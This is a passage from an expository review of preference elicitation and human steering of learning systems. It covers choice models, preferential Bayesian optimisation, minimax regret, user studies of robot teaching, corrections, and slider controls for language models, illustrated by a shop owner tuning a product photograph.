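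Users can also volunteer a preference by right-clicking a control and replacing it with another kind. Gajos says he and Weld added this option for the stage when Arnauld's questions no longer improved the model quickly. A replacement can be ambiguous, since someone who swaps a slider for a drop-down list may dislike sliders or may only want to get rid of tabs in the interface. Arnauld treats the swap as a dislike of sliders, which Gajos and Weld expect to be right in the vast majority of cases.

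Comparisons are harder when the options are abstract. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, cite an experiment by Aloysius and colleagues on decision-support software. Users accepted the software less readily when it made them compare attributes, such as salary against holidays, than when it let them score each attribute separately. They found the comparisons more effortful and thought the software was less accurate. This is compatible with Arnauld's success, because choosing between two visible layouts doesn't require weighing abstract qualities against each other.

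Pommeranz and colleagues tested how much effort people will accept. In their first study, 32 people stated their holiday preferences in eight ways. Each of the 27 possible holidays combined a location, a type of accommodation and a type of trip. Ordering all 27 took the most effort, and people liked it least. They liked ordering or rating single properties, such as "Alps" or "camping", which took little effort.

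They also liked a more laborious method, in which they started from a random holiday and changed one property at a time until they reached their favourite, then did the same to find the holiday they liked least. Only this method revealed how properties depended on each other. For 34% of participants, the best and worst holidays had a property in common. Someone might love camping by the Mediterranean and hate camping in Scandinavia, and a question about camping alone would miss the difference. A program that asks the shop owner to judge warmth without showing her the whole picture could miss a similar dependence.

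In the same study, people could rate holidays by adjusting the expression of a cartoon face, which recorded pleasure, arousal and dominance. They liked this as much as an ordinary rating scale, even though it took more effort. But when a simple algorithm turned the expressions into ranked lists of holidays, people judged the lists a poorer match for their preferences. Pommeranz and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm, which had to reduce three dimensions to a single ranking.

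Their second study looked at when people volunteer detail. In an online task, 41 people judged 30 songs and 30 pictures of celebrities. They had to give a thumbs-up, a neutral response or a thumbs-down, and could then add stars, a facial expression and finally free text. Most answers included only the required response. People gave more detail about things they owned, knew, liked or disliked. A program could therefore ask a follow-up question after a strong reaction and move on after a neutral one. Participants got nothing in return for extra detail, though, and someone who expects better recommendations might give more.

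In a third study, eight people tried four prototypes for stating job preferences and then designed their own in two groups. They wanted to see how their answers changed the list of suitable jobs while they were still answering. Both groups' designs showed a person's interests, specific preferences and matching job offers together. The participants had stated preferences for an imaginary 35-year-old father, so the study shows what they found helpful, but not whether such a display leads to more accurate answers.

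### Asking in words

Ratings, choices and rankings all restrict people to judging the outputs they are shown. If no picture shows the coat's buttons, the program can't learn from the owner's rankings that the buttons matter, but she could say so in answer to an open question.

Gajos asked people to choose between digital cameras and explain their choices. Some described a threshold, such as a minimum resolution. Others named a trade-off or a hypothetical case, such as choosing the other camera if it had cost the same. Thresholds, hypothetical cases and general preferences each improved predictions modestly but consistently when added to the training data, and each helped more than a list of relevant features. He presents these as pilot results, obtained with a relatively ineffective way of feeding explanations to the algorithm.

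Language models have since made it practical for a program to interview users entirely in words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced a method in which a language model asks a user open questions, or invents borderline cases for the user to judge, and then predicts the user's decisions. For the coat, the model might ask what customers need to see, then describe a picture with beautiful light and blurred stitching and ask whether the owner would publish it. The paper compares this method with user-written instructions and with active learning from examples, and concludes that an interview can overcome many of the problems of both.

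In a later test, using the answers better helped more than asking better questions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) presents OPEN, a system that combines a language model with an explicit statistical model of the user's preferences. When a language model made the predictions, open questions worked far better than pairwise ones. But OPEN's statistical model gained even more from pairwise answers, and it couldn't use open answers at all. With the cartoon face, too, people expressed more than the algorithm could use. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so they may now do more with open answers than this comparison suggests.

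Even a perfect listener would not make comparisons redundant. Open questions suit purposes and firm requirements, while comparisons suit qualities that she recognises on sight. A program could begin by asking her what the picture has to show, and then have her rank a few versions at a time. Other situations call for other forms:

| Situation | Form of question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People need to answer quickly | A choice between two outputs, with separate buttons for "equal" and "I don't know" | Each answer contains little, and both outputs may be bad |
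| Only a few rounds are possible, and people can view several outputs together | A ranking with distances | Rounds take longer, and the scale can drift |
| The program must know whether an output is good enough in itself | A rating, with fixed examples to show what each level means | The same number may mean different things at different times |
| Trained users have many short clips to compare against a clear goal | A comparison of groups | It takes concentration, and the generated pairs may mislead |
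| Liking for one feature depends on another | A choice between complete outputs, or a search that changes one feature at a time | It takes more effort than judging features separately |
| Someone has requirements that the outputs don't reveal | An open question, followed by concrete choices | The program may be unable to use the answer |
| Someone has no strong opinion about an output | A thumbs-up, neutral or thumbs-down, with further detail optional | The program learns little |

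## Learning from the answers and choosing the next question

The shop owner's program shows her two versions of the coat photograph, and she picks the brighter one. The program then has to work out how much to change its estimates of her taste and which versions to show her next. Both steps need a model of how people choose, because she may strongly prefer the brighter version, slightly prefer it, or have clicked on it by mistake.

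### From liking to choosing

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare options by impressions that vary from moment to moment. In his model, picture A has a fixed utility, *u*(A), and the owner's impression of it is *u*(A) plus a random error. The same goes for picture B, and she picks whichever makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the probability that she picks A is

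*P*(A over B) = Φ( (*u*(A) − *u*(B)) / (*σ*√2) )

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The √2 comes from combining the errors on the two pictures.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. In its modern form, a logistic curve replaces the normal one, which makes the sums easier:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) / *λ*))

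In this formula, exp(*x*) means *e*ˣ, where *e* is about 2.718, and *λ* is the noise level. A higher *λ* means people pick the worse option more often. If the two pictures have equal utility, the probability is 50%. If A's utility is higher by 2 and *λ* is 1, then exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the owner picks A with probability 1/1.135, or about 88%. Doubling *λ* lowers this to 73%, and the probability approaches 100% as *λ* approaches zero. Thurstone's model with *σ* = 1 gives 92% for the same gap, but the two models' curves nearly coincide when *λ* and *σ* are scaled to match.

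Both formulas use only the difference between utilities. Adding 10 to the utility of every picture would leave every probability unchanged, so choices between pictures can't show whether she likes any of them.

A program can treat a ranking as a series of choices, in which the owner picks one of four pictures as the best, then one of the remaining three, then one of the last two. Her chance of picking a given picture from a group is exp(*u*/*λ*) for that picture, divided by the sum of exp(*u*/*λ*) over the whole group. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model. Suppose pictures C, B, A and D have utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *λ* is 1. She has a 64% chance of picking C first, then a 67% chance of picking B, then a 73% chance of picking A. Multiplying these gives only a 31% chance that she ranks all four in the right order, so a program should expect mistakes in most rankings of this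 kind.

### What one answer changes

Bayesian optimisation uses a choice model to turn answers into estimates. Suppose that only the brightness is left to set, and that the program has narrowed the owner's ideal down to 0.3 or 0.7, with equal odds. The utility of a version is minus five times its distance from her ideal, and *λ* is 1. The program shows her the versions with brightness 0.3 and 0.7, and the method then runs through four steps:

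1. The *prior* states how probable each possibility was before the answer. Here it is 50% for each ideal.
2. The *likelihood* states how probable the answer would be under each possibility. If her ideal is 0.3, that version has a utility of 0 and the other has −2, so she picks 0.3 with a probability of 88%. If her ideal is 0.7, she picks 0.3 with a probability of 12%.
3. The *posterior* combines the two. Suppose she picks 0.3. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.44 and 0.06, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives an 88% probability that her ideal is 0.3.
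4. A rule called an *acquisition function* gives each possible next question a score based on the posterior, and the program asks the question with the highest score.

The posterior then becomes the prior for the next answer. The probability rises to 98% if she picks 0.3 again in the same comparison and falls back to 50% if she picks 0.7.

A real program has to consider far more than two possible utility functions. It commonly uses a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions under which similar settings probably have similar utilities. An answer about brightness 0.3 therefore changes the estimate for 0.35 much more than the estimate for 0.9.

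Standard Bayesian optimisation needs a score from each trial, such as a rating or a measured error. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) adapts it to choices between two options, called duels. The program estimates, for every pair of settings, the probability that one would beat the other, then rates each setting by its average chance of winning against all the others. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the setting with the highest average also has the highest utility, so the program reports it as the best guess.

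González and colleagues point out that a program can waste questions if it chooses the pair whose result is hardest to predict for the next duel, as is common in active learning. Two equally good pictures give a 50:50 result however often the owner compares them, so their result stays hard to predict. A better rule looks for pairs where the estimated *probability* is uncertain, because the program has little more to learn from repeating a duel once it has established that the result is close to 50:50.

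The rule that performed best in their tests, duelling Thompson sampling, combines this idea with a search for good settings. The program draws a random function from those that fit the answers so far, and picks the setting that wins most often under that function. As the opponent, it picks the setting against which the first one's chance of winning is most uncertain. The random functions differ widely early in the session, so the program tries many regions, then concentrates on the best one once the functions mostly agree.

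González and colleagues tested this on four mathematical functions with one or two settings, using simulated answers. Their rule consistently found the best solutions over 200 duels. A rival method that ignored the similarity between settings had to try each one before it improved, and on one function it took about 4,000 duels to nearly converge. But modelling pairs doubles the number of dimensions, so the photo editor's five settings would become ten dimensions. Many later methods avoid this by modelling the utility of single settings and inferring the outcomes of duels from that.

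### What the next question is for

A good question might reduce uncertainty, help find a good option quickly, or limit the worst loss the user could suffer. In the brightness example, these aims can lead to different questions and final recommendations.

Uncertainty can be measured in *bits*. If two ideals are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. After the owner compares 0.3 with 0.7, one ideal is 88% likely and the other 12%. This leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so her answer provides about 0.47 bits of information. Comparing 0.4 with 0.5 is much less useful. The utilities of these two versions differ by only 0.5 whichever ideal is right, so she picks the better one 62% of the time, and her answer provides about 0.04 bits.

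A program that counted only bits would rate a comparison between versions at 0 and 1 just as highly. One is again better by 2, so the answer again gives 0.47 bits. But both versions are far from anything the owner wants. The table lists the three questions, and its last column assumes that the program recommends the best setting it can after one answer. Without asking a question, the program could achieve an expected utility of at most −1.

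| Versions compared | Information gained | Expected utility of the better version shown | Expected utility of the final recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.47 bits | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.47 bits | −1.5 | −0.24 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.04 bits | −0.75 | −0.76 |

The third column, the *expected utility of the best option*, is itself a selection rule. For each possible set of options, the program calculates the utility of the best one under each utility function that fits the answers, then averages these values, weighted by each function's probability. It shows the set with the highest average. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) introduced the rule for two options, and *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended it to larger sets.

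Astudillo and colleagues prove that if people answer without error, a set of options that scores highest under the rule is also the best possible question for someone who can ask only one more. This is true even though the rule seems to ignore learning and only looks for options that the user might like. Suppose the program asks any question with two possible answers, and would recommend one picture after the first answer and another after the second. If it instead showed the owner those two pictures and let her choose between them, the result would be at least as good.

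When people's errors follow the logistic model, a two-option question selected by the rule is worth at most 0.28*λ* less than the best question would be with error-free answers. With four options, the limit is about 0.60*λ*. In the brightness example, an error-free answer would lead to a perfect version, with a utility of 0. With errors, the expected utility is −0.24, which is within the limit.

Some systems, such as shopping websites, have to make recommendations while they are still learning what customers want. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) shows that the best set of products to recommend is also the best set to ask about, so the website does not have to choose between serving customers well now and learning about them for later. The result applies only to planning one question ahead, which is what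 "myopically" means in the title, and a question that seems poor on its own might still be the best start to a series of five.

Rules borrowed from standard Bayesian optimisation can do badly when the answers are choices between options. *Expected improvement* favours options that might beat the best one found so far. Suppose the owner already has a good photograph on her website, and the program has a precise estimate of its utility. Showing that photograph again offers no improvement, so the rule leaves it out and compares new versions only with one another. The program may then never learn whether any of them is better than the one she has. Astudillo and colleagues prove that this can leave the program short of the best option, however many questions it asks.

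Astudillo and colleagues compared five selection rules in simulations on six problems, with 150 questions after a random start. With two options per question, choosing questions by the expected utility of the best option did better than the other four rules on five of the six problems. Showing four options let this rule reach a good result in fewer questions, and going from four to six helped less. The rule took 7 to 12 seconds to choose each question, longer than the one to three seconds that Fails and Olsen allowed for retraining Crayons. Astudillo and colleagues suggest preparing a next question for every possible answer while the user is still deciding.

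Whether a program should choose questions to gain information or to find good options depends on how the utility function will be used. *DT-PBO* (2025) distinguishes learning a complete model of someone's preferences from finding the option they like most. If the owner wants the program to edit her next forty photographs, it should ask about some settings she will probably dislike. For a single photograph, it doesn't matter whether she finds a green tint slightly worse than a purple one if she dislikes both.

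### Guarding against the worst case

A recommendation that is good on average may be bad for the owner if her preferences are unusual. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) drop the probabilities and keep only a set of utility functions that the user might have. The *regret* of recommending an option is the utility she loses by not getting her best option. The option's *maximum regret* is the largest such loss under any utility function in the set. The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, known as the *minimax regret* choice. In their worked example, five possible products have maximum regrets of 10, 7, 18, 15 and 15, so the program recommends the second.

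A coat brightness of 0.3 would give the owner a loss of 2 if her ideal were 0.7. At 0.5 her loss can be no more than 1, so 0.5 is the minimax choice. At equal odds, every brightness from 0.3 to 0.7 has the same expected utility, −1. If the odds move to 88 to 12, 0.3 has the highest expected utility, but the minimax choice stays at 0.5 because it doesn't depend on the odds.

Boutilier and colleagues also use regret to choose questions. Their program keeps an upper and a lower bound on the utility of each feature, and each answer tightens a bound. One strategy always halves the widest gap between bounds. It has the strongest theoretical guarantee, but it also asks about features that could not affect the decision. Another strategy considers only the current recommendation and the alternative that would cause the most regret, and it worked much better in practice. Their experiments relied on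 questions related to the gambles that Gajos and Weld avoided. The method can also use comparisons between options, though these make the calculation harder.

Critics call minimax regret too cautious. They also object that adding a third product can switch the recommendation from the first to the second, even though the program never recommends the third. A Bayesian would add that anyone who can list the possible utility functions can also estimate how probable they are. Boutilier and colleagues reply that good priors over many users' tastes are hard to construct, and that a high expected utility is "cold comfort" to someone for whom the recommendation turns out badly. They cite corporate buyers who wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might be missing out on. A guarantee can justify extra questions for a purchase on that scale, but the owner of a clothes shop has less need of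 one when choosing a photograph, because a poor photograph can be replaced.

### Questions that people can tell apart

A rule can choose excellent questions in theory and still be frustrating to use. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, studied this problem with people who taught robots by ranking the robots' movements. They began with two existing methods that had different weaknesses.

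One method chooses the question that maximises information gain. It looks for movements that differ clearly from one another but that the program predicts the user will like equally, because her ranking then shows which she prefers. Under the model that Dennler and colleagues use, as the program gets better at predicting her taste, the movements that still meet both conditions are mediocre ones. The user keeps ranking mediocre movements and sees no sign that the robot has learned anything, even though its estimate of her preferences is improving.

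The other method is CMA-ES, short for *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy*. It describes each movement by a few numbers and draws new movements from a normal distribution around a central point. After each ranking, it shifts the distribution towards the movements the user ranked highly and stretches it in directions that have brought improvement. The movements get better, but many come from near the centre and look almost the same, so people make more mistakes in ranking them.

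Dennler and colleagues' own method, CMA-ES-IG, adds one step. It draws many movements from the cloud, groups them into as many clusters as there are places on the screen, and shows the movement at the centre of each cluster, so the user sees a spread of options from a region that keeps improving. IG stands for "information gain", but the program relies on the spread between the clusters rather than calculating the gain of each question. This makes it much faster. With movements described by 32 numbers, it took about 5 milliseconds to choose a question, compared with more than 6 seconds for the method that calculates information gain.

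Dennler and colleagues first tested the three methods on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four options 30 times. CMA-ES-IG showed users better options on average, whatever the number of dimensions, but it did not always learn their preferences most accurately. They measured accuracy by how closely the estimated preferences matched the direction of the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. With four dimensions, information gain scored 0.93 and CMA-ES-IG 0.88. With 32 dimensions, CMA-ES-IG led by 0.52 to 0.37.

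They ran four more simulations, covering a moon lander, a car, robot faces and robot voices, each with four dimensions. They report that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 less accurate than the other methods. But in their table for robot voices, CMA-ES-IG scores 0.801 and information gain scores 0.852, a gap of 0.051.

Fourteen people then taught two real robots. One was an arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the other was a small tabletop robot that used gestures to express happiness, sadness or anger. Each person tried all three methods on both robots, without knowing the methods' names, and ranked three movements at a time. Afterwards they rated each method from 0 to 8 on how well the robot adapted to them and how easy it was to use. They also ranked the methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst.

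| Method | Adaptation (0–8) | Ease of use (0–8) | Average rank (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than both CMA-ES and information gain on adaptation and on rank. It scored significantly higher than CMA-ES on ease of use, but not significantly higher than information gain, which, like CMA-ES-IG, shows people clearly different movements.

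These are fourteen students' opinions of the teaching process. Nobody could measure how accurately each method had learned the students' preferences, because there was no independent record of those preferences. Information gain was the more accurate method in simulations with four and eight dimensions, and the arm's movements had four dimensions and the gestures had six. The students may therefore have preferred a method that learned slightly less about them. That could still be worthwhile if it keeps people ranking carefully for longer, but the study did not test this.

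### What the guarantees assume

The mathematical results above depend on the oracle assumption. In the choice models, this means that each answer depends only on the fixed utilities of the options shown and a random error that is independent of every other error. Viappiani and Boutilier assume that a "true" utility function lies behind every choice. They call this a methodological convenience and acknowledge research suggesting that people construct some of their preferences while deciding. The simulated users in the studies by González, Astudillo, Dennler and their colleagues all chose according to such a function, so the results show how well the rules work when the assumption holds. Later evidence shows that people often violate it.

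Astudillo and colleagues prove the main guarantee for the expected utility of the best option. When options from a finite set are shown two at a time, the expected gap between the recommended option and the best one shrinks faster than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. Their proof requires, among other things, that people answer correctly more than half the time whenever two options differ in utility. How much of the guarantee still holds when the oracle assumption fails depends on which part of the assumption fails.

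The model assumes that the owner's preferences are fixed. If her taste changes during the session, there is no single best option for the program to approach. The model also gives old answers the same weight as new ones. Suppose she has picked 0.3 over 0.7 five times and then comes to prefer 0.7. She has to pick 0.7 five times to bring the program back to even odds between the two, and until then it will keep recommending 0.3.

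**The models assume that preferences are complete**, so they can't represent someone who is unable to compare a warm, dark version with a cool, bright one. This is different from liking them equally. If she liked them equally, a slight improvement to one would make her prefer it, but if she can't compare them, she may remain just as undecided. A program that forces her to choose will treat an arbitrary answer as evidence about her utilities. An "I don't know" button can prevent this, but the guarantee then covers only the questions she answers, and the program may keep asking ones she can't. Ou and colleagues list nine optimisers that learn from people's ratings, choices or rankings. One models indifference, and none models incomplete preferences.

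A utility function can only represent transitive preferences. Suppose a user reliably prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent this, because *u*(A) would have to be higher than itself. If all three preferences are equally strong, the Bradley–Terry model fits them best by giving A, B and C the same utility, and treats the user's consistent answers as random errors. The program will still pick a winner, even though the user prefers one of the other options to it. González and colleagues' model of pairs could represent such a cycle, but their proof that the setting with the highest average is the best one requires a utility function.

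The program's confidence rises from 88% to 98% when the owner gives the same answer twice only because the model assumes that her errors are random and independent. If the errors share a cause, as they did under the screen's night mode, the 98% is unjustified. The harm is greatest when the bias makes her choose the worse version more than half the time, because each further question then tends to move the program further from her ideal. With minimax regret, even one random error can lead to a bad recommendation if the program treats answers as certain. One mistaken click on 0.3 would rule out 0.7, and the program would then recommend 0.3 and calculate a maximum regret of zero, although the owner's actual loss would be 2.

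## Steering by correction, demonstration and direct control

If the shop owner clicks on the wrong picture, answering more comparisons corrects the mistake slowly. She would rather undo the click or set the brightness to 0.7 herself. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment with CueFlik, a program in which people train an image classifier by picking example pictures. When participants could undo steps, remove labels and return to earlier versions of the model, they trained better classifiers in the same amount of time, even though they performed more actions.

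People can steer a system in several ways besides answering its questions:

| What the person does | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses data | Picking the pictures a classifier learns from, or removing faulty records | The program refits the model to different training data |
| Rewards or punishes | Telling a robot that its last move was good | The estimated value of that move goes up or down |
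| Demonstrates | Driving a route for a car to copy | The model becomes more likely to act the same way in similar situations |
| Corrects or intervenes | Grabbing the steering wheel | The program learns to prefer the person's action to its own, or revises its estimate of what the person values |
| Adds a constraint | Requiring two proteins to be in separate groups | The program rules out or penalises results that break the constraint |
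| Moves a control | Dragging a slider for formality | A setting changes directly |

A slider leaves the program little to infer, but the person has to know which way to move it. Giving a reward only requires the person to react, so the program has to infer what they were reacting to.

### Users are people, not oracles

Maya Cakmak and her colleagues (2010) tried active learning with people teaching a robot. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples, but people found the constant questions annoying and one-sided. Some reported that they had stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching. Teachers in this state are unlikely to notice that the robot has misunderstood something.

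Cakmak and her colleagues then let the robot ask only some of the time. In one version, it asked when certain conditions held, which depended partly on how good the person's own examples were. In another, it waited until the person said "Do you have any questions?" In this task, both versions learned as fast as the one that asked constantly, and people preferred them. People liked the version that waited for permission best because it gave them full control over the robot's questions.

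People also use feedback for purposes the designers didn't intend. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal (2008) had people train a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving it rewards, which they could attach to particular objects. The researchers said that participants couldn't tell the robot what to do next. People did so anyway, for example by rewarding an empty bowl that they wanted the robot to pick up.

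When a person gives a reward to guide a robot's future actions, an algorithm that treats every reward as feedback on past actions will credit it to whatever the robot has just done. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and algorithm so that people could give guidance about future actions, and the robot learned significantly better. The participants' earlier rewards were wrong answers under the oracle assumption, but they contained useful information.

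Other teachers also wanted more than rewards. Kaochar and colleagues (2011) let people teach a simulated drone through demonstrations, feedback or examples of a concept. Nobody taught through feedback alone, and people generally gave it after teaching the drone another way. A researcher was secretly producing the drone's responses, so the experiment shows how people want to teach but not how well an algorithm would learn from that teaching.

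Simone Stumpf and her colleagues (2007) showed people paper mock-ups of a program that sorted emails and explained its decisions, and asked them to correct its mistakes in any way they liked, without being limited by an interface. The participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback. They suggested new features for the program to consider, changed how much weight it should give to existing ones, and altered what information it extracted from the text.

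A comment about a feature can change a classifier more than a single label can. Moving a message from "news" to "résumés" gives the program one labelled example, while explaining that the word "job" suggests a résumé can affect every message that contains the word. Kulesza and colleagues (2011) built a classifier that accepted such comments. Users could ask why it had chosen one category over another, see a bar graph of how strongly it associated a word with each, and adjust the bars. Most participants significantly improved the classifier's accuracy, but all of them had difficulties. They struggled to choose which of thousands of words to adjust, and to understand why adjusting one changed the predictions for messages that seemed unrelated.

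### When praise keeps an agent from its goal

Thomaz and Breazeal also noticed that people gave far more positive rewards than negative ones. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone (2012) confirmed this bias in their experiments, which included training a simulated frog to reach water. They showed that the bias can make an agent avoid the goal people are teaching it to reach.

The reason lies in how reinforcement learning adds up rewards. An agent chooses actions for their long-term reward, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps later for 81%. Suppose a trainer gives the frog an average of +0.5 a step while it hops about, because most of its hops look promising. Wandering forever is then worth

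0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5

If the frog enters the water, it earns 1 and the task ends, so it gets no further rewards. An agent that maximises reward will stay out of the water. Raising the reward for reaching the water to 4 would not help, because wandering would still be worth more.

One remedy is to make the agent short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0, it compares only the next rewards and chooses 1 over 0.5. Any discount factor below 0.5 works in this example. Designers had already been using short-sighted agents, and Knox and Stone's result explained why they worked. But a short-sighted agent needs the trainer to reward each step, because it doesn't look ahead to the goal.

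Subtracting 0.5 from every reward seems simpler, but it works only while the trainer's average stays the same. Wandering would then be worth 0 and the water 0.5. If her average drops to 0.3 a step, each step counts as −0.2 and wandering is worth −2. The agent would then do better to end the task by failing, even if it got a reward of −1 for that, which counts as −1.5 after the subtraction.

In 2013 Knox and Stone found that agents could still be trained to consider long-term rewards if the task had no end. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and can go on earning rewards. A step into the water is now worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, while another step of wandering is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. Agents trained this way coped better than short-sighted ones when their surroundings changed, and behaved more sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

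### What a correction means

A driver who pulls a semi-autonomous car away from some traffic cones may dislike being near cones, or may just want to change lanes. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the pull on the wheel with what the driver says at the time.

The car scores each possible path by features such as its distance from cones and how well it keeps to its lane, each multiplied by a weight. After a correction, the car compares the corrected path with the one it had planned and raises the weight of any feature the correction increased. If a correction adds 1 to the distance from the cones and subtracts 0.5 from lane-keeping, a car that learns from that correction alone may raise the first weight by 1 and lower the second by 0.5. It may then keep to its lane less carefully even where there are no cones.

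QuickLAP also gives the driver's words to a language model, along with a description of the scene and of what the pull changed. The language model works out which features the words are about, how far each weight should shift, and how confident it is. For each feature, the program then calculates

new weight = old weight + (*σ*² × Δ + *μ*) / (*Λ* × *σ*² + 1)

Here Δ is the change the pull made to the feature, and *μ* is the shift the language model suggested. The variance *σ*² is low when the model is confident. *Λ* is the weight's resistance to change, which is low for features the driver mentioned and high for the rest.

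Suppose the driver says "Stay away from the cones", and the language model suggests a shift of 2 with a variance of 0.25. If *Λ* is 1, the cone weight rises by (0.25 × 1 + 2) / (0.25 + 1) = 1.8, mostly because of her words. If she only shouts "Stay away!", the variance might be 4, and the same suggested shift would raise the weight by (4 × 1 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 1.2, mostly because of the pull. She didn't mention the lane, so its weight might have a *Λ* of 100 and no suggested shift. With a variance of 4, the lane weight falls by only 0.005, instead of 0.5.

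In a simulation of a road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with pulls alone and 0.08 with QuickLAP. With a simulated robot arm, the error fell by 56%, from 0.10 to 0.04, although Abi Nader and colleagues claim in their summary a drop of more than 70% across both settings. A version that updated the weights from language alone did about as well in these simulations, because the simulated users' words matched the features neatly.

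Fifteen non-experts used a real steering wheel to teach a simulated car, and QuickLAP's error was significantly lower than that of learning from pulls on the wheel or language alone. People said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to none of the features, so its meaning had to come from the pull. One driver said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake.

Participants found QuickLAP more understandable and collaborative than learning from pulls alone, but not significantly easier to use, perhaps because they had to speak and steer at once. Recording and processing each correction took roughly three to six seconds, a long time on a real road. The researchers had shown participants the driving style to teach, so the study tested how well people can convey a given preference, not whether the program can learn their own.

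Corrections also require someone to watch the car. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) try to reduce this burden by learning more from each intervention. Their program shows where a simulated car will go over the next second if it continues its current action. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over.

Someone who takes over early keeps the car out of danger, so the recorded driving contains few examples of what to do in dangerous positions. To fill this gap, the program predicts the next four positions the car would have reached and assumes that the person's action would have been better than the car's in each. Each step of an intervention therefore produces five comparisons, one for the actual position and four for the predicted ones. The program trains the car on these with a logistic formula like the Bradley–Terry model's,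 and also trains it to copy what the person did.

The guesses become less reliable further ahead, because a gentle turn that would avoid a crash now may come too late four steps later. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the car can drive than the person. Looking further ahead tightens this limit by covering more of the positions the car will visit, but loosens it by making the comparisons less accurate. In their driving tests, looking four steps ahead worked best.

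After training with real people, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best rival method. People drove for about 2,900 of the 10,000 training steps, compared with 4,900 for that rival, and the training took 12 minutes. Cai and colleagues also ran tests with a trained neural network in place of the person. Success fell from 81% to 42% without the comparisons, and to 4% with the comparisons alone, so the gain depended on combining the guessed comparisons with real demonstrations.

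Only five people took part, all students with driving licences and video game experience, who had practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. The method assumes the person always knows the right action, so it would also copy a less skilled driver's mistakes into the predicted positions.

### Direct control and what it costs

People will work to control a system if they expect the benefits to justify the effort. Amershi and colleagues compare this to writing spreadsheet formulas, which people do when they expect it to save them work later.

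Some controls let people change the goal itself. Kapoor and colleagues (2010) built ManiMatrix, which shows a table of a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. Users click arrows to ask for fewer errors of one kind. The program then recalculates the boundary between categories and shows how the other errors have changed. Novices quickly learned to use it. A travel website could use such a table to decide how many genuine reviews it is willing to delete to catch more fakes.

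The shop owner could also lock some of her settings. If she locks the brightness at 0.7, the optimiser has four settings left to search instead of five. But she might lock it in the evening, when her screen's night mode makes her misjudge it, and the optimiser then couldn't try other brightness values until she unlocked it.

Control over the training data can help experts who know nothing about machine learning. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers ten minutes to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. The patient records used to train it had known flaws, including many zero values and far more patients without diabetes than with it. Half the participants steered the model manually by choosing which variables to include and setting their upper and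 lower limits. The other half chose which of an algorithm's proposed corrections to apply.

In the manual group, 84% of participants achieved higher accuracy than the default model, compared with 67% in the automated group. The average success rate of attempts was also higher in the manual group (0.71 compared with 0.51). Participants in the manual group had to click significantly more, but didn't retrain the model significantly more often. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two groups.

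It is less clear whether the participants' medical knowledge produced the gain. The study had no group of laypeople, who might also have raised the accuracy by trying different limits and keeping the ones that worked. A limit on blood glucose can remove faulty records, but it can also remove the records of unusual patients like those the model will be used on in a clinic. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that direct control may introduce biases or fit the model too closely to its data. One participant thought changing medical data directly was too risky. The researchers recommend combining manual and automated steering, having colleagues approve changes, and making every change reversible.

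Controls can also save effort if people don't have to describe what they want. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents sliders for revising text written by a language model. For each writing request, the program generates 30 versions and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. The program then finds up to three directions in which these activations vary most. Another language model compares the texts at the two ends of each direction and names the slider, for example "Formality". When the user moves the slider, the program shifts the activations along that direction while the model writes a new version, without changing the prompt or the model's trained weights.

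Sixteen people revised the same five texts, once with sliders and once by typing instructions. On a seven-point scale, they rated the effort at a median of 2 with sliders and 6 with instructions. Tasks took an average of 3.22 minutes with sliders and 5.72 with instructions. People made slightly more changes per task with sliders, so they saved time by making each change faster.

The sliders also offered changes that people said they wanted. Fifteen of the 16 participants disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in writing, but they had already seen the sliders' names, which makes it hard to judge what they would otherwise have asked for. Mallavarapu and Gu had eight other people compare the names with ones proposed by a commercial chatbot, without telling them which were which. These people preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons, but judged the individual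 names from both sources useful about equally often.

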